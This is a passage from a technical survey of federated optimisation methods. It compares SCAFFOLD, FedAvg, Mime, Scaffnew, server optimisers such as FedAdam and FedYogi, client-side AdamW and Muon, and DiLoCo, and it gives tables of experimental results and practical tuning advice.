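|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one full-batch step | 1 | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| SCAFFOLD | 5 | 152 | 20 | 10 |
| SCAFFOLD | 10 | 286 | 16 | 7 |
| SCAFFOLD | 20 | 266 | 11 | 4 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedAvg | 10 | 711 | 25 | 6 |
| FedAvg | 20 | Over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |

On sorted data, SCAFFOLD needed fewer rounds than FedAvg at every setting, and it was always faster than SGD. But like FedAvg, it was fastest with a single local epoch, which fits the theory that local steps are of limited use when curvatures differ. With 10% random data, both methods benefited from longer local training, and the gap between them was much smaller.

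FedProx took more than 1,000 rounds on the sorted data and between 794 and 979 with 10% random data. Karimireddy and colleagues fixed its penalty μ at 1 and acknowledged that tuning μ might have improved its performance. These results are therefore weak evidence against FedProx, since the best μ varied by a factor of 1,000 between datasets in the FedProx paper.

SCAFFOLD's advantage also depends on the target accuracy. With five local epochs on sorted data, SCAFFOLD reached 45% accuracy in 143 rounds and FedAvg in 179. Going from 45% to 50% took SCAFFOLD about ten more rounds and FedAvg about 250. This is consistent with drift mattering mainly near the optimum.

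Both methods needed more rounds when fewer clients took part in each one. With five clients per round, SCAFFOLD reached 45% accuracy in 290 rounds and FedAvg in 334. With one client, SCAFFOLD took 790 rounds and FedAvg more than 1,000. Going from 20 clients per round to one increased N/S, the ratio of total to sampled clients, by a factor of 20 and SCAFFOLD's rounds by a factor of 5.5.

The same paper includes a small test with a two-layer neural network. After 1,000 rounds on sorted data, SCAFFOLD reached 80.1% accuracy, FedAvg 78.7% and SGD 76.6%. Karimireddy and colleagues say that drawing conclusions about neural networks would require much more extensive experiments.

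### Why it did not help on phones

Reddi and colleagues at Google published a less favourable comparison in 2020. They simulated cross-device training on image and text tasks, with 10 or 50 clients per round. SCAFFOLD performed almost the same as FedAvg on the two tasks that used Stack Overflow posts, and worse on the others.

The Stack Overflow dataset has 342,477 clients. The next-word prediction task sampled 50 clients per round for 1,500 rounds, so on average about 90% of the selected clients had never taken part before. In the tag prediction task, which sampled ten clients per round, the figure was about 98%. A new client's c_i is zero, and the server's c is close to zero because it is an average over all clients, most of which have never contributed. The corrected step for a new client is therefore almost the same as a FedAvg step.

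On the other tasks, clients did return, but after many rounds. Reddi and colleagues suggest that the clients' control variates were stale by then and pushed the local steps in outdated directions. Their other explanation is that SCAFFOLD resembles variance-reduction methods such as SVRG, which often do worse than SGD on neural networks and tend to help only near a point where the gradient is zero. A run of a few thousand rounds may never get that close.

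The Google results don't contradict the EMNIST test, where each client took part in one round in five on average, had extremely skewed data and trained a convex model. Most of Google's tasks instead combined rare participation with neural networks, so the results can't show which of the two was responsible. Tests in which every client takes part separate the two factors.

### Neural networks with every client present

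Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, trained image classifiers on eight clients. All eight took part in every round and used exact gradients, so neither long absences nor minibatch noise could explain a failure. The correction relies on gradients changing little between rounds. Its error is roughly proportional to η_l K times the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current model. SCAFFOLD's guarantee therefore requires a sharpness below the order of 1/(η_l K).

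Neural networks often violate this condition. During gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it levels off at a value set by the step size, a state called the edge of stability. Khandelwal and colleagues found the same pattern in FedAvg and SCAFFOLD, and the final level hardly depended on K. In one SCAFFOLD run with a step size of 0.005, sharpness levelled off at about 1,250, whereas 1/(η_l K) is about 6 with their usual 32 local steps.

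They then measured how far each local update was from the true average gradient at the client's current model. In SCAFFOLD this error rose and fell with sharpness, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.81 after removing the overall trend, compared with −0.16 to 0.16 in FedAvg. On CIFAR-10, where sharpness stayed high, FedAvg reached a lower training loss in all six settings. On MNIST, where sharpness fell towards zero, SCAFFOLD did better in all six, and in one of them its loss was 0.0067 against FedAvg's 0.0642. The networks had up to seven convolutional layers on both datasets, so depth alone does not explain why SCAFFOLD did worse on CIFAR-10.

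This is good evidence that outdated corrections are a problem even when clients return every round. But the experiments used at most a few thousand images and compared the methods on training loss, not test accuracy.

Tovmasvan and colleagues saw a similar problem in a larger network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients for 400 rounds. With IID data, SCAFFOLD beat minibatch SGD with the same number of gradients per round. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, which gives the kind of skewed data SCAFFOLD was designed for, it did worse. The best client step size for 40 local steps fell from 0.2 on IID data to 0.00003 on the skewed split, so the clients could barely change their models. They had also replaced batch normalisation, a layer that keeps running statistics of its inputs, because SCAFFOLD does not correct drift in those statistics.

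Xiao and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round. It collapsed with all five random seeds on CIFAR-10 and with four of five on handwriting split by writer. On Shakespeare's plays, it completed every run and was the most accurate method they tested, 4.77 percentage points ahead of their own method, FedStop. They tuned most of the competing methods but not SCAFFOLD, so the collapses may come from an unsuitable step size. An operator who tries SCAFFOLD on a neural network should tune its step sizes separately and watch for sudden jumps in the loss.

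### Minibatch noise and the number of clients

A federated method has linear speed-up if doubling the number of clients halves the number of gradients each client must compute to reach the same accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SCAFFOLD has linear speed-up, but only with a small client step size and a large server step size. Mangold and colleagues object that these step sizes essentially turn SCAFFOLD into minibatch SGD, and that practitioners rarely use this combination.

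A 2025 paper proved linear speed-up with a server step size of 1. The proof covers strongly convex losses with every client participating, and treats the shared model and the control variates together as one random process. The control variates stay noisy however many clients there are, but their errors largely cancel in the average. The variance of the shared model therefore has a main term proportional to η_l/N, plus smaller terms that do not depend on N.

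Those smaller terms limit the speed-up. In simulations with 100 local steps, the error on logistic regression fell as the number of clients rose from 10 to 1,000, but not from 1,000 to 10,000. On linear regression, which has a quadratic loss, the error kept falling.

The limit comes partly from the bias that minibatch noise causes when a loss is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* gives a formula for the part of this bias that more clients do not reduce. For a model with one parameter and clients that all have the same loss, it is approximately

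−η_l² · (K − 1)(5K − 1)/(12K) · f‴σ²/f″

for SCAFFOLD, where f″ and f‴ are the second and third derivatives at the minimum. For FedAvg, the middle factor is (K − 1)/4. SCAFFOLD's bias is therefore 1.5 times FedAvg's with two local steps, and approaches 1.67 times with many. The noisy control variates push the clients' models further apart, and the uneven curvature turns this extra spread into a shift of the average. Halving the client step size reduces this part of the bias to a quarter.

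When clients are identical, SCAFFOLD has no drift to correct and only adds noise. When clients differ, the drift it removes is usually much larger than the noise it adds, because the error from drift is proportional to η_l and the error from noise to η_l². But FedAvg may be more accurate if minibatches are very small and the clients' data are similar.

### Communication and memory

SCAFFOLD sends two vectors in each direction and FedAvg sends one, so each SCAFFOLD round takes twice as much communication. This changes the EMNIST comparison. On fully sorted data with one local epoch, SCAFFOLD's 77 rounds used as much communication as 154 FedAvg rounds, still well below the 258 FedAvg needed. With 10% random data, FedAvg sent less at every setting. For example, at five epochs SCAFFOLD's 20 rounds used as much as 40 FedAvg rounds, and FedAvg needed 34.

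Hospitals can avoid the extra communication if they all take part in every round. Each hospital can then update its own correction by adding (y_i − x_new)/(K η_l) when the new shared model arrives. Mangold and colleagues analyse this form of SCAFFOLD, in which the clients and the server exchange only models.

Each client still has to keep a vector as large as the model between rounds, which takes 28 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at four bytes each. *ReasFlow* (2026) describes storing and communicating such vectors as a substantial burden for modern large models. Training only a small part of the model reduces this burden.

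Bandaru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Remote IoT over LPWAN*, tested SCAFFOLD in a simulation of bridge monitoring over slow, long-range radio. Each of seven clients held sensor data of a single class, such as missing or drifting signals. The clients trained only the last layers of an image model, about 2.1 million parameters, and compressed each update from 8.4 MB to about 5 kB. SCAFFOLD reached about 90% accuracy with perfect links and no compression, and 83% with compression and a suitable radio setting. When the radio setting suited only the client with the most data, accuracy levelled off at 68%, because losing a client meant losing all the data for its class. Bandaru and colleagues did not run FedAvg for comparison, so the study shows that SCAFFOLD can work in such a network but not how much the correction contributed.

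### Successors

Mime replaces the stored client control variates with fresh ones. The clients in a round first compute their gradients at the shared model x, and the server sends back the average, c. In each local step, a client computes the gradient of the same minibatch at both y_i and x, and uses

g_i(y_i) − g_i(x) + c.

Mime's clients can delete everything after the round, so the method also works on phones. But each round needs an additional exchange before local training, and each local step needs two gradients. Mime also sends clients the server's optimiser state, such as its momentum, and holds it fixed during the round so that every client applies the same state. A simpler version, MimeLite, keeps the shared optimiser state but drops the gradient correction. According to Tovmasvan and colleagues, a variant called MimeMVR has a guarantee for non-convex losses even if only one client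 trains locally in each round, but the guarantee assumes that curvatures are similar across examples.

ProxSkip, known in its federated form as Scaffnew, keeps the stored corrections but makes the number of local steps random. After each local step, the clients communicate with probability p, so they take 1/p steps between exchanges on average. At each exchange, they update their corrections as SCAFFOLD does with all clients present, but with p in place of 1/K. With exact gradients and strongly convex losses, this reduces the number of exchanges from the order of L/μ to the order of √(L/μ), ignoring a logarithmic factor. If L/μ is 10,000, the number falls from about 10,000 to about 100. The result doesn't require clients to be similar, but in the basic method all of them must take part in every exchange.

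Noisy gradients weaken this guarantee. Mangold and colleagues note that, with such noise, the original analysis needed a number of exchanges proportional to 1/ε to reach a typical distance ε from the optimum. A later analysis brought this number back to √(L/μ) times a logarithm. Neither analysis proved linear speed-up, and nobody yet knows whether one method can have both linear speed-up and the smaller number of exchanges.

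Other variants address stale corrections or deep networks. SCAFFOLD-M mixes each corrected gradient with the average direction of the previous round, a form of momentum that improves the guarantee when few clients take part. Amplified SCAFFOLD is designed for clients that are available in cycles, such as phones that charge at night. Khandelwal and colleagues also cite two groups that corrected only the last layer of a neural network and got better results than with the full correction. This also reduces memory use and communication, because the control variates cover only that layer.

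## Adding momentum and adaptive step sizes on the server and the clients

SCAFFOLD and its successors change the clients' local steps. A server can also speed up training while the clients keep running plain SGD, by making better use of the updates they send. Let Δ be the weighted average of the client updates in a round. FedAvg sets

x ← x + Δ = x − η_g (−Δ), with η_g = 1.

Adding the average client update Δ to the global model is a gradient descent step with −Δ, which Reddi and colleagues call the pseudo-gradient, in place of the gradient, so the server can use a different step size or optimiser. The general scheme, FedOpt, combines a client optimiser with a server optimiser. FedAvg is the case where both are SGD and the server step size is 1.

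### The server's update rules

FedAvgM adds momentum. The server keeps a running sum m of past updates, in which older ones count for less, and moves the model by that sum:

m ← βm + Δ, then x ← x + η_g m.

With the usual β of 0.9, m would grow towards ten times Δ if the same update arrived every round, while updates that alternate in direction would largely cancel. This helps when the server samples different clients each round, because m smooths out the differences between their updates.

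FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi also give each parameter its own step size. All three apply the following rules to every parameter separately:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)Δ, then x ← x + η_g m / (√v + ε).

Here m is a weighted average of past updates, v measures how large the parameter's updates have been, and ε is the adaptivity constant. The methods differ only in how they compute v.

- FedAdagrad: v ← v + Δ². Since v never falls, the steps tend to shrink throughout training.
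- FedAdam: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)Δ². Old updates fade, over roughly 100 rounds when β₂ is 0.99.
- FedYogi: v ← v − (1 − β₂)Δ² sign(v − Δ²). The sign is 1 when v is larger than Δ² and −1 when it is smaller, so v moves towards Δ² by (1 − β₂)Δ².

FedYogi differs from FedAdam mainly when updates suddenly become small. If v is 1 and the next Δ² is 0.01, FedAdam lowers v to 0.9901 and FedYogi lowers it only to 0.9999. FedYogi's steps therefore grow more slowly. This is meant to avoid known cases in which Adam fails to converge.

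The constant ε limits how large a step can become. When √v is much smaller than ε, the denominator stays close to ε, and the method behaves like momentum with a fixed step size.

The server has to store m and, for the adaptive methods, v. The clients send exactly what they send in FedAvg.

### One parameter through two rounds of FedAdam

Suppose η_g = 0.01, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001. The server starts with m = 0 and v = ε² = 0.000001, and one parameter receives average updates of 0.02 and then 0.01.

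| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| m | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0028 |
| v | 0.00000499 | 0.00000594 |
| √v + ε | 0.00323 | 0.00344 |
| Change in the parameter | 0.0062 | 0.0081 |

FedAvg would have changed the parameter by 0.02 and then 0.01. FedAdam's second change is larger than its first, even though the update has halved, because m is still building up from zero.

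A second parameter with updates ten times as large, 0.2 and 0.1, would change by 0.0095 and 0.0120. These changes are only about 1.5 times as large as the first parameter's, because the second parameter's v is larger too.

This scaling matters most for text. A client whose text lacks a word sends an update close to zero for the parameters tied to that word. If a common word's parameter receives the same average update in every round, and a rare word's parameter receives it once in 100 rounds, FedAvg moves the common word's parameter 100 times as far. With the settings above, and updates large enough for ε not to matter, FedAdam moves it only about 12 times as far. FedAdam also takes this larger step for a rare update when the update comes from an attacker.

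### Why the pseudo-gradient is biased

With several local steps per round, client drift makes −Δ a biased estimate of the gradient. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 5, a round of five local steps starting at the optimum gives a pseudo-gradient of 0.090, although the true gradient there is zero, so the server moves the model away from the optimum.

The pseudo-gradient can also be very noisy, because noise in a client's early local steps changes where it computes the later ones. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, add that −Δ is generally not the gradient of any function.

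Changing the server optimiser does not remove this bias. With exact gradients and every client present, FedAvgM and FedAdam can converge only to a point where Δ is zero. In the example with five local steps, that point is 0.703, the same wrong value that FedAvg reaches. Momentum and separate step sizes change how fast the model gets there.

The client step size η_l has to decay for the model to converge to the optimum, because reducing η_l moves the resting point towards the optimum and reducing the server step size η_g does not. Reddi and colleagues' theorem uses an η_l proportional to 1/(K√R) for a run of R rounds with K local steps each, and they note that the analysis extends to a step size that decays as the inverse square root of the round number.

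The server can compensate for small local steps with a large η_g. With ten local steps of size 0.01, η_g = 4 takes the example to its resting point of 0.808 in one round instead of 16. A real model's loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others, so no single η_g can suit all its parameters this well, which is one reason to give each parameter its own step size.

For non-convex losses, this schedule and a suitably large η_g guarantee that the squared gradient of f falls in proportion to 1/√(NKR), where N is the number of clients. The differences between clients appear in separate terms that fall at least as fast as 1/R, so they matter less as training continues but do not disappear after a finite number of rounds.

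Increasing the number of local steps K reduces the number of rounds as long as K is at most of the order of Rσ_l²/σ_g², where σ_l² is the variance of a client's minibatch gradients and σ_g² is the variance between clients' gradients. The proof covers full participation without momentum, although Reddi and colleagues say it extends to client sampling and momentum. They conclude that choosing step sizes carefully reduces the effect of heterogeneity without removing it, and that very different clients may still need control variates, which can be combined with any of these server optimisers.

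### Results on seven tasks

Reddi and colleagues compared these server optimisers in the same simulations in which SCAFFOLD did no better than FedAvg. They used seven tasks from five datasets. Three are naturally divided into clients, such as the users of Stack Overflow, while the two CIFAR photograph datasets had to be split artificially. Clients trained for one local epoch per round, and training lasted 1,500 to 4,000 rounds.

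The step sizes η_l and η_g were tuned by grid search for every method, as was ε for the adaptive methods. Since FedAvg's server step size was tuned too, the other methods' gains do not come from tuning η_g alone. The table gives validation results, as percentages, averaged over the last 100 rounds.

| Task | FedAvg | FedAvgM | FedAdam | FedYogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
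| CIFAR-100 photographs | 44.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| Handwritten characters | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 56.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 19.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Stack Overflow, tags | 30.0 | 36.9 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

The tag task uses recall, the share of a post's true tags that appear among the model's five best guesses. The other rows give accuracy.

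On CIFAR-100, momentum accounted for almost all of the gain over FedAvg. FedAvgM scored 7.7 points higher than FedAvg, and FedAdam added another 0.1. On next-word prediction, momentum added 4.3 points and adaptive step sizes added another 1.4.

On tag prediction, momentum added 6.9 points, and separate step sizes for each parameter added another 28.9. The model is a logistic regression on the words in a post, so a rare word has its own parameters, which most clients never change. FedAdagrad did best, with 67.1%.

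Separate step sizes can also help when the data has no rare words. The seventh task was to compress and reconstruct handwritten characters. FedAvgM's mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.65, compared with 1.01 for FedAdam and 0.98 for FedYogi. FedAdagrad's was 4.20, perhaps because its step sizes had shrunk too early.

All the methods in the table were within a point of one another on handwriting recognition and Shakespeare. FedAdam and FedYogi were less sensitive to step sizes than FedAvgM on next-word prediction. An operator with image data could therefore start with server momentum, which stores one vector on the server, and move to FedAdam or FedYogi if the inputs include many rare features.

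### Adaptive optimisers on the clients

The largest models in these tests were a convolutional network and small recurrent networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, train poorly with plain SGD, and an adaptive optimiser on the server does not fix this. In *FedAdamW*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-100 with labels split very unevenly across clients. FedAvg reached 27.1% accuracy and FedAdam 23.5%. When each client instead ran AdamW and the server averaged the models as usual, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

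AdamW applies the Adam rule to every minibatch gradient and also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It factorises its momentum matrix M as UΣVᵀ, where the singular values in Σ measure how strong M is in each of its main directions. It then updates the weights along UVᵀ, which gives all these directions equal strength.

Both optimisers build up state from past gradients. On a client, those gradients come from that client's data alone, so clients end up with different step sizes for the same parameter. The server then averages updates that the clients have scaled differently.

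This can distort the average even with one local step. In the example with curvatures 1 and 5, the client gradients at x = 0.5 are 0.5 and −2.5. Their average is −1, so plain SGD would move the model to the right. Adam's first step after a reset divides the gradient by its own magnitude, so its length is η_l whatever the gradient's size. The two clients therefore move the same distance in opposite directions, and the average stays at 0.5. The average also stays where it started from any other point between the clients' minima at 0 and 1.

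The operator must choose each client's optimiser state at the start of a round. Resetting it to zero takes the fewest resources and also suits phones. The server can instead average the clients' states and send the result back, so that every client starts with the same state. The FedAdamW paper compares these options on ViT-Tiny, where m is AdamW's momentum and v its average of squared gradients. The middle column gives the number of values per exchange in millions, of which the model itself accounts for 5.7.

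| State at the start of a round | Communication | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both reset to zero | 5.7 | 36.86% |
| Average of the clients' m | 11.4 | 37.12% |
| Average of the clients' v | 11.4 | 38.01% |
| Average of both | 17.1 | 38.12% |
| One averaged value of v per block of parameters | 5.7 | 38.15% |

Most of the benefit comes from v, and a coarse version of it is enough. Clients send only the mean of v over each block of weights, such as those of one attention head. Averaging m adds almost nothing, presumably because momentum adapts within a few of the 50 local steps.

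A third option is to freeze the server's state during the round, as Mime and MimeLite do. With v fixed, every client multiplies its gradient by the same factor for each parameter, so a single local step followed by averaging gives exactly the step the server would have taken with the average gradient. The model in the example would move to the right again. The server has to send up to two extra vectors, and Mime also needs an extra exchange before local training. Liu and colleagues did not include freezing in their comparison, so it is unclear how accurate it is relative to the other options.

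### FedAdamW, FedMuon and their successors

FedAdamW combines the block averages with a correction for drift. In each local step, the client adds half of the previous round's average direction to its own AdamW step. *FedMuon* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, mixes the two directions equally and also starts each client from the average of the clients' momentum matrices. Both papers include an experiment that divides CIFAR-100 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and runs for 300 rounds, with ten clients per round and 50 local steps.

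| Method | ResNet-18 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 60.3% | 27.1% |
| AdamW on clients, state reset | 59.0% | 36.9% |
| FedAdamW | 63.0% | 39.9% |
| Muon on clients, state reset | 66.7% | 40.5% |
| FedMuon | 73.1% | 48.2% |

Using AdamW instead of plain SGD on the clients gave no gain on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but almost ten points on the transformer. Muon helped both networks.

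Momentum matters more for Muon than for AdamW. Without momentum averaging, FedMuon's accuracy fell to 69.1% on ResNet-18 and 43.7% on ViT-Tiny. Sending the full momentum doubles communication, but keeping only the largest 5% of its singular values increases communication by 5%, and gave accuracies of 72.6% and 47.7%, respectively.

Some of the reported figures conflict. On ResNet-18 with mildly unequal labels, the FedAdamW paper reports 48.7% for FedCM, which also mixes the previous average direction into local steps. The FedMuon paper reports 70.4% for FedCM under the same stated settings, which is higher than FedAdamW's 66.1%.

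The FedAdamW paper also gives three accuracies, 36.9%, 37.4% and 38.2%, for what appears to be the same variant of the method, although it reports spreads between runs of about 0.1 points. It states that FedAdamW averaged 81.8% over seven language tasks, but the individual results average 81.2%. The best competitor averaged 79.1%. These discrepancies are much smaller than FedMuon's advantage of several points over local Muon, but not much smaller than FedAdamW's advantage.

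Liu and colleagues prove that FedAdamW and FedMuon converge at a rate that does not depend on how much the clients differ. However, their proofs assume zero momentum, while their experiments use 0.9 for FedAdamW and 0.98 for FedMuon.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Preconditioner Drift*, extended the approach to other optimisers under the name FedPAC. On ResNet-18 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, Muon on the clients reached 67.3%, seven points above FedAvg. At 0.05, where clients differ more, it fell to 49.9%, seven points below FedAvg. FedPAC with Muon reached 71.9% at 0.1 and 65.6% at 0.05.

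The effect was similar but smaller with SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system to account for correlations between gradients. At 0.05, SOAP reached 58.2% with separate states and 64.2% with FedPAC. Averaging the state without mixing in the previous direction gave 62.1%, and mixing without averaging gave 61.1%, so each part helps by itself.

SOAP requires more communication because its state is larger. On ViT-Tiny, communication per round rose from 22.8 MB to 68.4 MB, and accuracy rose from 41.7% to 47.6%. With compression, communication rose to 25.1 MB and accuracy to 46.8%.

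The gains were much smaller on pretrained models and on text. With a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, FedAvg reached 89.3% accuracy and the best version of FedPAC reached 90.7%. With 20 clients and text from the C4 web corpus, switching from SGD to AdamW on the clients reduced the training loss of a language model with 60 million parameters from 4.16 to 3.21. Replacing AdamW with SOAP reduced it to 3.15, and adding FedPAC's corrections reduced it to 3.12. With 350 million parameters, SOAP reached a lower loss without the corrections (3.31) than with them (3.34). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FedPAC may do worse than the uncorrected optimiser when clients' data are close to IID.

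Privacy noise raises every squared gradient on average, which makes v too large and AdamW's steps too small. *DP-FedAdamW* (2026) removes this bias from v and, like FedAdamW, sends only block means. *On Provable Benefits of Muon in Federated Learning* (Zhang and Gao, 2025) proposes another method called FedMuon, whose step size does not depend on constants that an operator rarely knows, such as the smoothness L.

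### Momentum between data centres

DiLoCo, the method for training language models across sites with slow links, has the same two levels, with AdamW on each site, or replica, for H local steps and then a server step. This outer step, as the field calls it, uses Nesterov momentum, a variant that adds the newest update once more on top of the momentum:

m ← βm + Δ, then x ← x + η_g (Δ + βm).

According to *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026), the published recipe uses η_g = 0.7 and β = 0.9. The first outer step is then 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times the average update, and if every round produced the same update, the step would approach seven times that update. In the original DiLoCo experiments, this outer optimiser gave a much better model than plain averaging. Unlike most federated clients, the replicas keep their AdamW state from round to round and never exchange it.

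Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with data-parallel training, in which the replicas average their gradients at every step. They tuned both methods on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion. DiLoCo's replicas synchronised every 30 steps. The table gives the loss of data-parallel training on held-out text and how much DiLoCo's loss differed from it.

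| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

DiLoCo with a single replica saves no communication, yet it beat data-parallel training at every model size. The outer momentum step therefore helps even when the work isn't split, and this benefit can offset part of the harm from splitting it when DiLoCo is compared with data-parallel training. Two replicas performed slightly worse than one, or equally well, at every size.

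According to the formula Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results, doubling the number of replicas raises the loss by about 0.8%. The increase in loss relative to data-parallel training shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters.

The best outer step size hardly depended on the size of the model, so an operator can tune it on a small model. It rose with the number of replicas and with H. DiLoCo also reduced the bandwidth needed to keep processors busy half the time. In a simulation with a 10-billion-parameter model, this fell from 105 gigabits per second with data-parallel training to 3 gigabits per second with DiLoCo synchronising every 50 steps.

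Charles and colleagues used at most eight replicas. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) used up to 96 in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, with a model of 512 million parameters and a fixed total amount of text. The loss was higher than in data-parallel training with the same optimiser, by 12% with AdamW on the replicas, 7.7% with Muon, 4.4% with SOAP and about 2% with SPlus, which uses only the signs of the momentum in SOAP's rotated coordinates.

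Much of this damage occurs without drift. Belilovsky and colleagues repeated the test on a model of 178 million parameters with a single local step and plain averaging. The replicas had no time to drift apart, and their data came from the same source. With 64 replicas, AdamW's loss was 9.6% higher than with data-parallel training, compared with 11.4% higher after 30 local steps with outer momentum. The comparison is not exact because the outer steps differed.

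This again happens because each replica rescales its own gradient before the server averages. With more replicas, each one gets a smaller share of every batch, so its gradients are noisier and its v is less reliable. Belilovsky and colleagues reduce the problem by making v average over the same amount of text however many replicas there are. When the number of replicas changes from R₀ to R, they raise β₂ to the power R₀/R, so a value of 0.99 for eight replicas becomes 0.9987 for 64. Their AdamW results already include this change, which few earlier DiLoCo studies made.

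The newest DiLoCo methods mostly address failures and delays. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* keeps the Nesterov step but averages the lengths and directions of the updates separately. With eight groups of processors, the method matched data-parallel training for models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The Google team also simulated failures on 1.2 million chips while training a 5-billion-parameter model. The processors did useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for data-parallel training that could drop and re-add failed machines. Average scores on text tests were 69.8 and 69.7 respectively. But merging updates as soon as any one group had reported lowered quality. In a test with mixed hardware, the text score was 51.4, compared with 54.4 when the server waited for all eight groups and 55.3 when it waited briefly for others to join. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*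 proposes replacing the Nesterov step with an Adam-type step that accounts for each update's age.

### From similar shards to different clients

As in the Covenant-72B run, the replicas in these studies draw on the same body of text. Charles and colleagues divided each batch evenly among them, so every replica had the same loss on average and differences between replicas caused no bias. The remaining effects come from noise and from rescaling gradients before averaging them. DiLoCo's results are therefore probably an upper limit on its performance across hospitals or phones, where the data differ.

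Server momentum is the part of DiLoCo most likely to carry over to training across hospitals, since Reddi and colleagues found that it helped when clients' data differed naturally. The best server step size may not carry over. In DiLoCo it rose with the number of local steps, but across hospitals more local steps also add bias, which a larger server step does not correct.

Decoupled DiLoCo's weighting is also harder to transfer to clients with different data, because it gives more weight to groups that have processed more text since the last merge. If all groups use the same batch size, that weight is proportional to the number of steps taken. This is sensible for similar shards, but for hospitals it would favour whichever one has the fastest computers. FedNova corrects this objective inconsistency.

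Optimisers on the clients transfer least reliably from one setting to another. Clients can keep optimiser state between rounds only if they return often, so phones would have to start from zero or from a state that the server sends. When clients' data differ greatly, separate states can also turn a gain into a loss, as when Muon fell from seven points above FedAvg to seven below. Hospitals that want to train a transformer with AdamW, Muon or SOAP should therefore test an averaged state, at least in its compressed form. The image tests behind this advice all came from one research group and used artificial label splits, so the gain between real hospitals could be considerably smaller.

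## Choosing and tuning a method

Every addition to FedAvg requires more communication, client memory or tuning time, and each one addresses a different fault. An operator should therefore find out which fault is causing problems before adding anything. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

### Check which methods the clients allow

The operator first needs to know how often each client returns and whether clients can store a vector as large as the model. If the same clients, such as hospitals, join almost every round, any of the methods can be used. If clients return but miss most rounds, the operator should first try methods that don't require clients to store anything between rounds, because stored corrections go out of date. SCAFFOLD and FedDyn are unsuitable if the server can't recognise returning clients or if most clients take part only once.

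It also helps to count how often each client takes part. In a *FedeRage* (2026) test with uneven availability, the baseline methods effectively never sampled the three least available clients. Correcting drift can't help clients that never take part, so in that case the operator should change the sampling first.

The table compares the main options. Wang and colleagues give the communication costs of most of these methods, counting traffic both to and from the server. Mime and MimeLite also need an extra pass over each client's data in every round.

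| Method | Fault addressed | Communication relative to FedAvg | Client memory between rounds | Extra settings | If few clients take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx | Clients move too far in a round | 1 | None | μ | Suitable |
| FedNova | Unequal numbers of local steps distort the weights | 1, plus a step count | None | None | Suitable |
| FedAvgM | Slow progress, noise between rounds | 1 | None | η_g, β | Suitable, smooths out client sampling |
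| FedAdam, FedYogi | Parameters need different step sizes | 1 | None | η_g, β₁, β₂, ε | Suitable |
| SCAFFOLD | Client drift | 2 | One vector | η_g | Corrections go out of date |
| FedDyn | Client drift | 1 | One vector | Penalty strength | Corrections go out of date |
| MimeLite | Clients' optimiser states diverge | 1.5 | None | Those of the shared optimiser | Suitable |
| Mime | Client drift, diverging optimiser states | 2 | None | Those of the shared optimiser | Suitable |

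Security is a separate criterion, since some of these methods also change what a malicious client can do.

### Measure drift and the possible gain

The next step is to train with few and with many local steps, retuning the client step size each time.

- If more local steps keep reducing the number of rounds and the final loss stays the same, drift is mild and FedAvg probably needs no correction.
- If the final loss gets worse with more local steps, the operator should first try fewer steps or a client step size that decays.
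- If clients have different data and take unequal numbers of steps, the operator should equalise the steps or use FedNova.
- If some clients do badly even with one local step per round, a single model may not suit them, and personalisation is a better remedy.

In a simulation, the operator can also shuffle all the examples among the clients and train again, as Wang and colleagues suggest. The difference in accuracy gives a rough idea of how much a correction could recover. In *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021), FedAvg reached 70.4% on CIFAR-10 when the data were shuffled and 68.2% when the clients had different label proportions, a loss of 2.2 points. SCAFFOLD reached 69.8% with the different label proportions. Not all of its 1.6-point gain over FedAvg came from correcting drift, because it was also 1.1 points ahead on the shuffled data, where there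 was little drift to correct.

### Tune FedAvg, then the server, then add a correction

The baseline is FedAvg with a tuned client step size and number of local steps. If the best value of either is the largest or smallest one tried, the operator should extend the range.

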